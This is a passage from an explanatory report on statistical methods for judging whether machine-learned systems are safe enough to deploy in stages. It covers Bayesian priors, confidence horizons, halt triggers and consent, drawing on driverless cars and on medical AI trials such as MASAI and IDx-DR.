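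The method is most practical for less extreme claims. Suppose that before a silent trial, a hospital is 90% confident that a dosing program recommends a dangerous dose at most once in 10,000 times. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the hospital needs 830 recommendations with no dangerous dose, which it could check on its own. The classical method requires 2,995.

### What could justify 90%?

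Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, suggest basing the starting value of θ on experience. An assessor would estimate what fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use, then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. This standard is demanding, because even records for 29 comparable systems that all met the target would only just support a success rate of 90% with classical 95% confidence. Few developers of machine-learned systems have such records. Experience with similar systems can also give reason for less optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, cite an evaluation of 16 leading pedestrian detectors on six datasets, in which errors persisted.

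A good engineering process is weaker evidence of reliability for machine learning than for conventional software because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, engineers can't directly check a learned model's design against its requirements. Careful data collection and testing make gross errors less likely, but on their own they seem a poor basis for 90% confidence in a very low failure rate.

Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles by 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues. A developer would need about 21 billion simulated miles without a death to put a 90% upper bound on the death rate at a hundredth of the human rate, or about 2.1 billion to put it at a tenth. But no number of simulated miles will reveal the rare events that, as Koopman and Wagner warned, a simulator built from recordings leaves out.

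The most promising source is a simple backup that doesn't rely on machine learning, such as a subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify it by conventional methods, and if it can prevent accidents by itself, they don't need to prove much about the learned system. Other examples are a fixed maximum dose on an insulin pump and a hard limit on a trading program's positions. But a maximum dose doesn't prevent doses that are too low, and a car has to detect a hazard before it can stop for it. The backup's success rate also depends on the kinds of emergency that the main system causes, which can change when developers retrain that system. A θ of 0.9 is therefore defensible when the backup covers the harm in the claim, but much harder to defend when the case rests on the learned system.

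Supervised driving produces plenty of data on takeovers by safety drivers. Developers can extrapolate from a decline in takeovers to plan tests, but they can't infer a death rate from it. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight statistical models to 528 takeovers from 51 months of Waymo's tests. Most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic until they were recalibrated. After recalibration, the best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover, while human drivers average 92 million miles per death. If the latest update made the car worse, the forecast also won't reflect it until the next failure.

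An assessor still has to turn this evidence into a value for θ. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for eliciting expert judgement, which analysts have used in assessing the risks of nuclear power stations. These methods make the judgement easier to audit, but it is still not a measurement. If experts can reasonably defend several values of θ, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each. For the car, the results for 0.8 and 0.9 differ by 75 million miles. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues called supporting sufficiently strong priors for driverless cars an unsolved problem.

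### Counting the same evidence twice

The confidence reached at one stage can serve as the prior for the next, as long as each piece of evidence is counted only once. Suppose an assessor starts at 50% and the car drives 137 million miles without a death. The odds of human-level safety rise to about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. If the assessor now sets θ at 0.81 because of those miles, and then includes the same miles in n, the result is 95%, which should require 273 million miles without a death.

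Double counting is usually harder to spot than this. Developers may build a simulator from road logs and then present the clean simulation and the clean logs as two separate findings. An expert panel may choose a high θ because its members have heard about a successful silent trial, and the same trial then appears in the safety case as new evidence. The assessor can prevent this by listing the data behind each part of the prior and leaving those data out of the new count. Evidence from an earlier software version or another city also needs an argument about how that version or city compares with the current one.

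Assessors can also go wrong by reusing a cautious prior for a different question. One prior gives the least confidence that the death rate is below a given limit, and a different prior gives the highest *expected* death rate. In the example with θ = 0.9, after a billion clean miles, the first prior gives an expected rate of 1.1 deaths per 10 billion miles, and the second gives 1.5. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing a worst-case prior in this way always makes the result too optimistic, so an assessor has to work out the least favourable prior again for each quantity.

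### When a clean record reduces confidence

These calculations all assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, let the assessor assign a probability to the tests being dependent. Their model has a second unknown, the chance that a failure is followed by another. If failures tend to come in clusters, so do successes, and a long run without failures may be just one cluster of successes.

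In the extreme case, a system either passes every test in a run or fails every one. If it fails 10% of the time overall, it has a 90% chance of a clean run, however long the run is. A good system that fails independently once in 100,000 tests has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and only a 0.005% chance of passing a million. So a long enough clean run is better evidence for the bad system than for the good one. This could happen in practice if the test cases are all easy, the procedure that generates them never reaches the inputs that cause trouble, or the program that marks the answers misses failures.

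The effect can be large even if the assessor has little doubt about independence. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system with a target of one failure in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor assumes independence, the 99% upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 1 in 10, about 2,100 times higher.

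Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would pass any number of tests. An assessor may reasonably believe that a simple shutdown system in a nuclear reactor might be faultless, but not a learned driving system. A few failures can also help, because they prove that the results are not all the same. Confidence can then eventually approach certainty, although each failure greatly increases the testing required.

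These are worst-case results, and most clean records are less misleading. But an assessor needs evidence against the pessimistic explanations, which more tests of the same kind don't provide. In a silent trial of an X-ray system, for example, the hospital could include films with confirmed cancers to check that its marking procedure detects when the system misses one.

### Missing details in failure logs

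Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper examines the effect of logging failures without recording their type. They consider a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. The assessor is 90% confident that the monitor's total error rate is at or below 1.09 in 10 billion, and wants 95% confidence in a weaker limit.

The missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures, but it makes a large difference after even one. If the failure follows about 900 billion clean decisions, an assessor who doesn't know its type needs roughly 10 billion more to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows the type, and assumes only a tiny minimum rate for each kind of error, needs about 10 trillion. If the evidence can't rule out that a good monitor makes only one kind of error, no number of clean decisions is enough.

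The better-informed assessor is more pessimistic because they know what kind of error occurred. Suppose it was a missed danger. If a good monitor almost never misses a danger and nearly all its errors are needless interventions, a single miss is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. The assessor with the coarse log can't draw that inference, because the log records only that an error happened. Both assessors used the most cautious prior their model allowed, but that prior guarantees caution only relative to the evidence used in the calculation.

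The figures are illustrative because Salako and Muhammad did not calibrate them to real vehicles. Their model also assumes that the labels in the detailed log are correct. The same problem would arise in a hospital that counted an X-ray system's "errors" without separating missed cancers from false alarms. If nobody can recover the missing details, Salako and Muhammad propose calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that fits the log and using the lowest result. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two missed dangers, two needless interventions, or one of each.

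## How fast can use be widened as evidence comes in?

Even a confident assessor needs 69 million miles without a death before calling a car as safe as a human driver, and most pilots cover far less. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose that the assessor ask at each gate whether the system will probably get through its next period of use without a mishap, which is a more modest question than whether its mishap rate is below some limit. If so, the period goes ahead, and completing it without a mishap may justify a longer or busier one. "Mishap" can mean a death, any crash or a near miss, as long as everyone keeps to one meaning.

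In a staged release, a regulator deciding whether 20 vehicles may run for a year mainly needs to know how likely they are to hurt someone in that year.

### The model and the theorem

The model treats use as a series of trips, each with the same unknown chance of a mishap, independent of the others. Bishop and colleagues begin with systems so simple that they might contain no dangerous design fault at all. The assessor supplies one number, θ, which is the probability that the system is fault-free. This is conservative Bayesian inference with a target rate of zero. A fault-free system never causes a mishap, because the model counts only mishaps that come from the system's design, and leaves out burst tyres and other people's reckless driving. A faulty system has some chance q of a mishap on each trip. After n clean trips, the probability that the next m trips are also clean is

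[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ]

The numerator is the chance of n + m clean trips in a row, and the denominator is the chance of the n clean trips already made.

Nobody knows q, but Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved that the assessor can manage without it. Their proof has two steps:

1. Suppose a faulty system could have any of several values of q. Replace them with the single value that gives the same chance of n clean trips. The bottom of the fraction stays the same, and the top can only fall. When the values vary, the systems that survive n trips tend to be the better ones, which are also more likely to survive the next m.
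2. Now vary that single value. If q is near 1, a faulty system would have failed at once, so a clean record almost proves that the system is fault-free. If q is near 0, even a faulty system is nearly harmless. The probability of a clean future is lowest somewhere in between, for a system good enough to have got this far and bad enough to fail soon.

The second step explains why an assumption that sounds strict can lead to overconfidence. An assessor who assumes that any faulty system fails often will conclude, after a few trips without a failure, that the system being assessed is perfect.

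With the worst q, the probability of no mishap in the next period depends only on θ and on how long that period is compared with the clean record. The confidence horizon is the longest further period for which this probability stays at or above the required level. Bishop and colleagues write it as k times the length of the clean record.

Suppose θ = 0.92, the required confidence is 95% and the next period is five times as long as the last. The least favourable faulty system would have had a 69% chance of a clean record so far, so that record raises the probability that the system is fault-free only from 92% to 94.3%. If the system is faulty, it has an 84% chance of a mishap in the next period. Multiplying this by the remaining 5.7% probability of a fault gives a 4.8% risk of a mishap, just under the 5% limit.

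The table gives Bishop and colleagues' calculations of the θ required for each horizon. The last column is for a steadily growing fleet.

| Horizon as a multiple of past use (k) | θ for 90% confidence | θ for 95% | θ for 99% | Horizon as a multiple of past time, growing fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9.05 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
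| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The further an assessor wants to extend use beyond the system's clean record, the more their confidence depends on what they believed beforehand rather than on the record. To go a hundred times further, they must already believe nearly everything the record is supposed to show. But an assessor who starts out thinking the system is as likely to be faulty as not can be 95% confident that the next period will be free of failures, if it is a fifth as long as the last.

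That prior can again come from a developer's record with similar systems. Strigini and Povyakalo add that it can come from checks known to catch a high share of faults. But even expensive verification can miss a serious fault. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket.

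### Why a growing fleet has less time

Bishop and colleagues give an example of a fleet for a confined site, such as self-driving trucks in an open mine. The operator runs 5 vehicles for 24 months without a mishap, a record of 120 vehicle-months. With θ = 0.92 and 95% confidence required, k is 5, so the horizon is another 600 vehicle-months, or ten years for five vehicles.

At month 24, however, the operator starts adding 10 vehicles a month. The fleet has 15 vehicles in the first month of expansion, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth, for a total of 600 vehicle-months. It therefore uses up the horizon in ten months instead of ten years, although the vehicles themselves are the same. If those ten months are clean, the record reaches 720 vehicle-months and the new horizon is 3,600. If the fleet keeps growing at the same pace, it will use that up in another 18 months.

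The operator can avoid the worst of the drop by expanding in two stages. If it adds 3 vehicles a month for the first year and 10 a month after that, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

The same thing happens to any fleet that grows at a steady rate. Total use then increases with the square of the time since production began, because there are more vehicles and the older ones keep running. Reaching the horizon means multiplying total use by k + 1, which means multiplying the elapsed time by √(k + 1). In calendar time, the horizon is therefore

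(√(k + 1) − 1) × the time since production began

For k = 5, the horizon is 1.45 times the elapsed time if production is steady, compared with 5 times for a constant fleet. The rate of production doesn't affect the horizon if it stays constant, but a sudden increase shortens it. After five years of steady production, the horizon is 7.2 years. If the factory then quadruples its output, the horizon drops to 4.5 years and doesn't return to 7.2 until the eighth year.

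The horizon's length in calendar time matters because people need time to investigate and repair faults. If finding the cause of a crash takes a year, a ten-month horizon is too short, and the operator should add vehicles more slowly. The total risk stays bounded even if permission is renewed at each horizon. If θ really is 0.92, the chance that the fleet ever has a mishap of this kind is at most 8%.

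### When the result holds

Like the rule of three, the calculation assumes that the system doesn't change and that future trips resemble past ones. Failure-free driving in summer doesn't justify a prediction about winter, and a single test vehicle can't sample every region where the fleet will run. Bishop and colleagues think many self-driving machines in mines, factories and metros could meet these conditions, because their surroundings are simple and operators avoid changing critical software. A simple safety monitor, such as one that brakes for a fixed obstacle, might also have a good chance of being fault-free.

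A car on public roads has no chance of being fault-free, but Bishop and colleagues offer an approximation for its first months of testing. Suppose a developer is 80% sure that its car causes at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of no accident in each period. Over a short distance, a car that good is practically fault-free, so k is 3, and the next period can be three times as long as all the accident-free driving so far. One car drives 10,000 kilometres in the first month, three cars each drive that far in the second, and nine do so in the third. After these 13 vehicle-months without an accident, the horizon is 39 more, which nine cars will use up in 4.3 months. The approximation holds for about 100 vehicle-months.

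The horizon limits how much harm a stage is likely to do, which is a much weaker result than showing that the car is safe. The 39 vehicle-months amount to 390,000 kilometres, and a car with 27 times the assumed accident rate would also have a 90% chance of covering that distance without an accident. A developer who wants to claim that the car is as good as a human driver therefore still needs evidence about its accident rate.

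A single mishap also ends the argument, because it proves that the system is not fault-free and so reduces θ to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit, because engineers normally take a supposedly faultless product out of service when it fails, and either fix the fault or show that the design wasn't to blame. That response suits a mine truck that should never have a mishap, but a large road fleet will have accidents even if it is acceptably safe. At exactly one accident per 100 million kilometres, the chance of at least one is about 10% in the first 10 million kilometres and 50% in the first 70 million. Bishop and colleagues say that their method can't yet handle the period when a fleet has had some accidents but too few for ordinary statistics.

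### Going ahead without proof

Koopman and Wagner contrast positive trust balance with traditional safety engineering, which expects the first unit sold to be safe enough for full production, with no further changes needed apart from recalls. They doubt that testing can support such a claim for machine learning, and they point out that even a developer who could afford a full road trial couldn't afford to repeat it before every software update. Positive trust balance therefore requires a reasonable expectation of safety at launch and a commitment to reduce the remaining uncertainty afterwards. It has four parts:

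- Before launch, the developer does as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable.
- Engineers follow established safety standards for the conventional software and avoid known bad practices in the learned parts, such as training a model on the data meant for validating it.
- After launch, the company tracks safety performance indicators, which are measures tied to particular claims in the safety case. It responds to every incident, including near misses.
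- The company has a strong and open safety culture.

Koopman and Wagner require a car to be acceptably safe before release, as far as anyone can reasonably tell, and use feedback afterwards in case that judgement is wrong. An obvious objection is that a company could set a low standard and promise the public that it will fix whatever goes wrong, since testing before launch is expensive and updates afterwards are cheap. But their approach rules out low initial goals justified by later updates. They also don't accept the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for skipping well-known practices elsewhere in the car.

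The reply makes clear what an honest developer should do, but it gives outsiders little protection from a dishonest or overoptimistic one. Before launch, a regulator can inspect test records and engineering documents, but not the company's willingness to withdraw its cars two years later, when that would be costly. Much of the argument depends on safety culture, which is the hardest part to measure. Koopman and Wagner also don't quantify a "reasonable" expectation. A regulator can rely less on the company's intentions by making some of the promise a condition of release. It could limit the fleet to what its confidence horizon supports, require reports of near misses, and let permission lapse unless the company produces the next set of results.

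### What a gate should fix beforehand

A gate requires five decisions before its stage begins: what to measure, what sample to use, what result counts as a pass, what stops the stage early, and what happens after a stop. One example is a hospital moving a dosing program from a silent trial to supervised use.

The measure has to be specific because general words hide disagreements. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) note that there is no standard definition of safety for driverless vehicles, or for transport in general. Two companies could therefore both report safe pilots and mean different things. The hospital might count any recommendation that two pharmacists, working separately, both judge dangerous. It should also say what happens when they disagree.

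The silent trial needs enough cases of each kind the program will handle. If the hospital wants to use the program at night and on patients with kidney disease, the trial must include enough night cases and enough patients with kidney disease. It should count consecutive cases so that nobody can leave out a week with poor results. If the trial ends with too few cases, the program stays at its current stage, because a shortage of data is not evidence that it works well.

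The claim and the prior determine the threshold. With the 90% prior confidence assumed earlier for such a program, the threshold would be 830 recommendations in a row without a dangerous dose. If the hospital plans to check the results more than once, it must allow for that in advance.

A halt trigger must stop a stage while it is under way, before the harm it guards against occurs. Deaths are too rare to serve as the trigger. In a pilot of a million miles, a car ten times as deadly as human drivers has only about a 10% chance of killing anyone, so a rule based on deaths will usually miss the danger. Near misses are more useful, but with any trigger, reducing false alarms means slower detection. Suppose a shuttle service drives 20,000 miles a month and accepts one serious near miss per 10,000 miles, or an average of two a month. If the average triples to six, a rule that halts the service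 at six near misses in a month has an 80% chance of catching the increase within two months. The same rule has an 18% chance of halting an acceptable service in any one year. Halting at five raises these chances to 92% and 48%. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a delay would be, and managers should make it before the service starts, because afterwards they may want to defend the service.

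In Xu and colleagues' design for osteoporosis care, each safety rule has a defined trigger, a response, an owner and a record of the event. Repeated overrides by clinicians, falling performance, bias against a subgroup or a safety event can lead to an alert, a restriction, suspension or renewed validation. These graded responses help because people hesitate to use a trigger whose only effect is to shut everything down.

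Pulling a program back needs as much planning as widening its use. The hospital must know whether a halted program returns to silent running or to an older version, and staff must still be able to calculate doses without it. The plan should also state what evidence would allow the program back into use. After a dangerous dose, another 830 clean recommendations are not enough, because the failure also undermines the 90% confidence that made 830 sufficient.

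Many schemes also cap how widely a system can be used. According to RAND, American manufacturers could at one time sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years under each exemption from federal safety standards. A cap like this limits the damage if a car turns out to be dangerous. But a fixed cap doesn't grow with the evidence, as a confidence horizon does, so it can be too high for a poorly tested car and too low for one with a long clean record.

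### The cost of waiting

Each gate takes time, and people die on the roads in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) compared releasing driverless cars to consumers when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses a computer model to estimate yearly deaths with and without driverless cars. The estimates depend on assumptions about how much Americans will drive, how fast driverless cars will spread, how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether older cars can receive the improvements. RAND ran the model for 500 possible futures. Early release saved more lives than waiting in most of them in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

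In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of American driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In a second scenario, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars. People adopt these faster, so they reach 80% of driving in 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year wait leads to 520,000 more deaths, an average of 26,000 for each year of delay.

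The early cars do better partly because they learn by driving. Kalra and Groves found that waiting could come close only if cars improved rapidly without wide deployment, which they considered implausible. Some caution is reasonable here. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may not steadily reduce its failures, and might just make the rate go up and down. Kalra and Groves's guide to the model, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), also makes clear that it doesn't predict how fast cars will improve or spread. Users supply those assumptions. (RAND discloses that Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

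More seriously, the model treats the car's safety at release as known. Koopman and Wagner point this out, and their own proposal accounts for the uncertainty. Confirming a 10% lower death rate takes about 51 billion miles by Kalra and Paddock's formula, or more than 2,000 years for a fleet of 100 cars. In practice, then, the rule "release at 10% better" becomes "release when the developer believes the car is 10% better", and the model doesn't cover the case where the developer is wrong. Kalra herself told RAND that it was still an open question how to know, before wide use, when cars have reached a given level of safety.

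Suppose driverless cars take over 1% of American driving, about 30 billion miles a year, in which human drivers would kill about 330 people. If the cars are 10% safer, they save 33 lives in a year. If they are 50% more dangerous, they cause 164 more deaths. If those are the only two possibilities, the developer has to be at least 83% sure that the cars are safer for the switch to reduce expected deaths in the first year. Later safety improvements could justify a lower figure, but only if they happen.

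So the RAND study gives good reason not to demand near-perfection, but little reason to oppose gates. The deaths it attributes to waiting come from a delay of 20 years. Holding a fleet at its present size for six months would lead to a comparable number of deaths per month only if it delayed everything that follows by six months, and the fleet keeps driving and improving during the hold. Releasing too early could also cause the longest delay. Kalra said a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and that the right answer probably lay between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". The full report reached a similar conclusion, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

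### People who never agreed to the risk

Adding up lives also leaves out who bears the risk. Most of the million lives in RAND's scenario are those of people on the roads decades after release. The people who might die because the first cars were worse than expected are on the roads now. Some of them are pedestrians who get nothing from the service and, unlike passengers in a driverless taxi, have not chosen to take the risk.

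Defenders of early release can answer that pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. If a driverless car replaces a more dangerous human driver, pedestrians are better off, and requiring their special consent would protect a worse arrangement. This is a good answer when the car is known to be safer for pedestrians, but in the early stages nobody knows that, and an overall improvement doesn't establish it. Suppose that out of every 100 road deaths, 80 are people in vehicles and 20 are pedestrians. A car that reduces deaths in vehicles to 60 but raises pedestrian deaths to 30 is 10% safer overall, so it passes the lower of Kalra and Groves's thresholds while killing 50% more pedestrians. A gate should therefore have a separate limit for people outside the vehicle.

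Developers cannot ask every pedestrian in a city for permission, so a rule requiring it would end road testing. They can reduce the need for consent by keeping the added risk small, using safety drivers where they help, and starting on streets with few pedestrians. An elected city council can approve a pilot on residents' behalf after seeing the evidence, though this is weaker than individual consent because residents who object still have to use the streets where the cars are tested. Public reporting and prompt compensation would give those residents something in return.

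Hospitals have less excuse for using a new system on people without their consent, because they can usually ask. A silent trial, in which the system's output doesn't affect care, mainly requires the use of patients' data. Once the output can affect care, the hospital can tell patients that the system is new, what is uncertain about it and whether ordinary care is available instead. Someone whose condition responds badly to existing treatment may accept a risk that another patient would refuse. Patients lose that choice if the hospital introduces the system as a routine upgrade and runs every scan through it, when the evidence may be no better than it was in the trial. In finance, a fund's clients can agree to let a new program trade their money, but other people in the market can't agree to the disruption it might cause, so they have to be protected by limits on the program's positions.

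Early release might save lives, which is a reason to keep the stages short. But that doesn't entitle a developer to choose who takes the first risks, especially when those people could have been asked or a smaller pilot would have provided the same evidence.

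## What have staged trials of medical AI shown?

Hospitals can often test a new system more rigorously than road operators can, because they can randomly assign patients to the new method or the old one and compare the results. The largest such trial in cancer screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran in Sweden's public breast-screening programme and released its results in three parts.

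### Sweden's mammography trial

In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to AI-supported reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the AI group, a program called Transpara (version 1.7, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*) scored each examination for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

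Research on stored images came first. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds. Two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible and whether the AI had marked the right place. Like other tests on stored data, the study could not show how radiologists would respond to the marks.

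The trial first released an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), and the researchers claimed only that detection had not declined. The rate of false positives, where doctors recall a healthy woman for more tests, was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings, an average of about 1.1 per woman instead of 2. These results were good enough to continue the trial. The interim analysis did not test the trial's main outcome, so it gave the trial no extra chance to pass on that outcome.

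The second release covered detection in the full trial. The detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without it, a 29% increase, and AI still reduced readings by 44%. The third release, in January 2026, reported the main outcome, interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They tend to be aggressive, so a lower rate is better.

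| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### "Not worse" and "12% fewer"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a 20% margin, so AI-supported reading would count as "not worse" if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above that of standard reading. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met this test.

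But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. For every million women screened, the results are compatible with anything from about 620 fewer interval cancers to about 320 more.

Many readers will have come away believing that the AI reduced interval cancers, which the trial did not establish. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", which is correct for the women in the trial. The headline of The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* attributed that reduction to the AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, instead calls the reduction nonsignificant.

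The AI also passed narrowly. By a standard approximation, two more interval cancers in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past 1.20. With so few cases, the AI group needed roughly 10% fewer interval cancers than the control group to pass. If the two methods were equally good, the AI had less than a one in four chance of passing, so a failure would have been weak evidence against it.

The choice of margin is a value judgement. The researchers treated any increase smaller than 20%, or about 350 more interval cancers per million women screened, as tolerable. A health service with plenty of radiologists might reasonably want a smaller margin, while one about to cancel screening sessions for lack of staff might accept a larger one.

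Lund University also reported fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group. Gommers and colleagues presented these comparisons only descriptively. The widest gap was in the more aggressive subtypes, with 43 cases in the AI group and 59 in the control group. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 11% of the time, even before accounting for the other subgroup comparisons.

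### Finding more cancer and helping patients

Sensitivity is the trial's strongest result in the AI's favour (p = 0.031), but about two-thirds of the improvement comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from fewer appearing later. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. It was 74% in the control group and 80.5% with AI, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55). If interval cancers had stayed at the control group's 1.76, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to 78%.

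Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. If the two groups had the same underlying risk, most of the extra cancers would not have surfaced within two years. Some would have grown until the next screening, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused symptoms, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. The European position paper sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is encouraging, although a cancer that would never have caused symptoms could also fit that description. The next screening round will be a better test, because if AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

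All of these outcomes are surrogates for what matters to patients, such as whether they die of breast cancer. Interval cancers are a better surrogate than detection because overdiagnosis can't reduce them. Measuring deaths directly would be very slow. Suppose 2 in 1,000 screened women die of breast cancer within ten years and AI prevents a tenth of those deaths. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need about 750,000 women in each group, and the software it tested would no longer be in use by the time it finished. Health services will have to rely on surrogates, so they should at least choose ones that can't improve while patients get worse care.

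### One country, one product, one round

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration. MASAI tested Transpara 1.7 with Swedish radiologists, in a programme where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Where one radiologist is the norm, as in the United States, there is no second reading to eliminate, and a trial would compare the AI with a different standard of care. Other products might rank the same mammograms differently. A later section covers updates to Transpara.

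Studies outside Sweden also link AI to higher detection. The European position paper cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* examines AI in the German programme, where two radiologists also read each mammogram. These studies make it less likely that the increase in detection was peculiar to Sweden. Without randomisation, though, clinics or radiologists that use AI may differ from those that don't. Again, a higher detection rate doesn't show how much of the increase is overdiagnosis.

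A single screening round also can't show how radiologists will behave after years of working with the scores. A radiologist who has read thousands of low-scoring mammograms without finding a cancer may start to look less carefully. The trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists, so it doesn't support removing them. Gommers told The ASCO Post that at least one radiologist must still read each screening.

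Many Swedish regions had begun introducing AI-supported screening before Lund University announced the interval cancer results, so they based their decisions on the evidence about detection and workload. This turned out well, but a region that wanted the main outcome to inform its decision should have waited for those results.

### Between the laboratory and the randomised trial

MASAI could enrol tens of thousands of women because a radiologist still read every mammogram. When a mistake could do more damage, or when nobody knows how staff will respond to a system, researchers need to take smaller steps first.

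A silent trial of MASAI's triage rule could have shown how many local women would score 10, and how many cancers two radiologists found in examinations scoring 9 or lower, which the rule would assign to only one reader. *Performance across different versions*, a retrospective study, found that Transpara 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, so about one in eight would have had only one reader under the rule. Neither a silent trial nor stored data could show whether that reader would miss those cancers.

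That requires a small study in which clinicians use the output on real patients. In 2022, Vasey and colleagues published DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for such studies. It has 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Under the guideline, researchers should describe who used the system and how they learned to use it, how it changed the workflow, how often users agreed with its recommendations, what errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone modified the system during the study.

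These details can prevent an avoidable failure in a large trial. If doctors on one ward dismiss most of a system's warnings because they arrive after the drug round, the hospital can change the timing before it enrols 10,000 patients. Without the small study, it might find no benefit in the large trial and wrongly conclude that the predictions were useless. But small studies provide little evidence about rare harms. If 50 patients come through without a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate is still about 6% by the 3/n rule. DECIDE-AI also sets no pass marks, so a study of a bad system can still report every item properly.

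Large trials have their own guidelines, SPIRIT-AI for the trial plan and CONSORT-AI for the published report. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, researchers following SPIRIT-AI should specify in advance how they will handle updates to the model, and CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on matters such as the software's version and how people interacted with it.

### An eye test without a specialist

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known early trial of an AI system working without a clinician's interpretation. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can lead to blindness. Staff at ten American primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes, and the program, IDx-DR, classified each person as having or not having more than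 mild disease. The researchers compared its results with an expert centre's readings of more detailed images.

The test's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set beforehand. Only about 200 participants had the disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the true figure could have been below the 85% goal. The FDA authorised the test in April 2018.

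The trial established how accurate the test was in ordinary clinics, but it had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the test changed patients' care. Wolf and colleagues examined part of that question in ACCESS (2024), a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. Completing an examination is still a surrogate for keeping one's sight, but no accuracy study could have revealed this effect on patients' care, which probably matters more here than a few percentage points of sensitivity.

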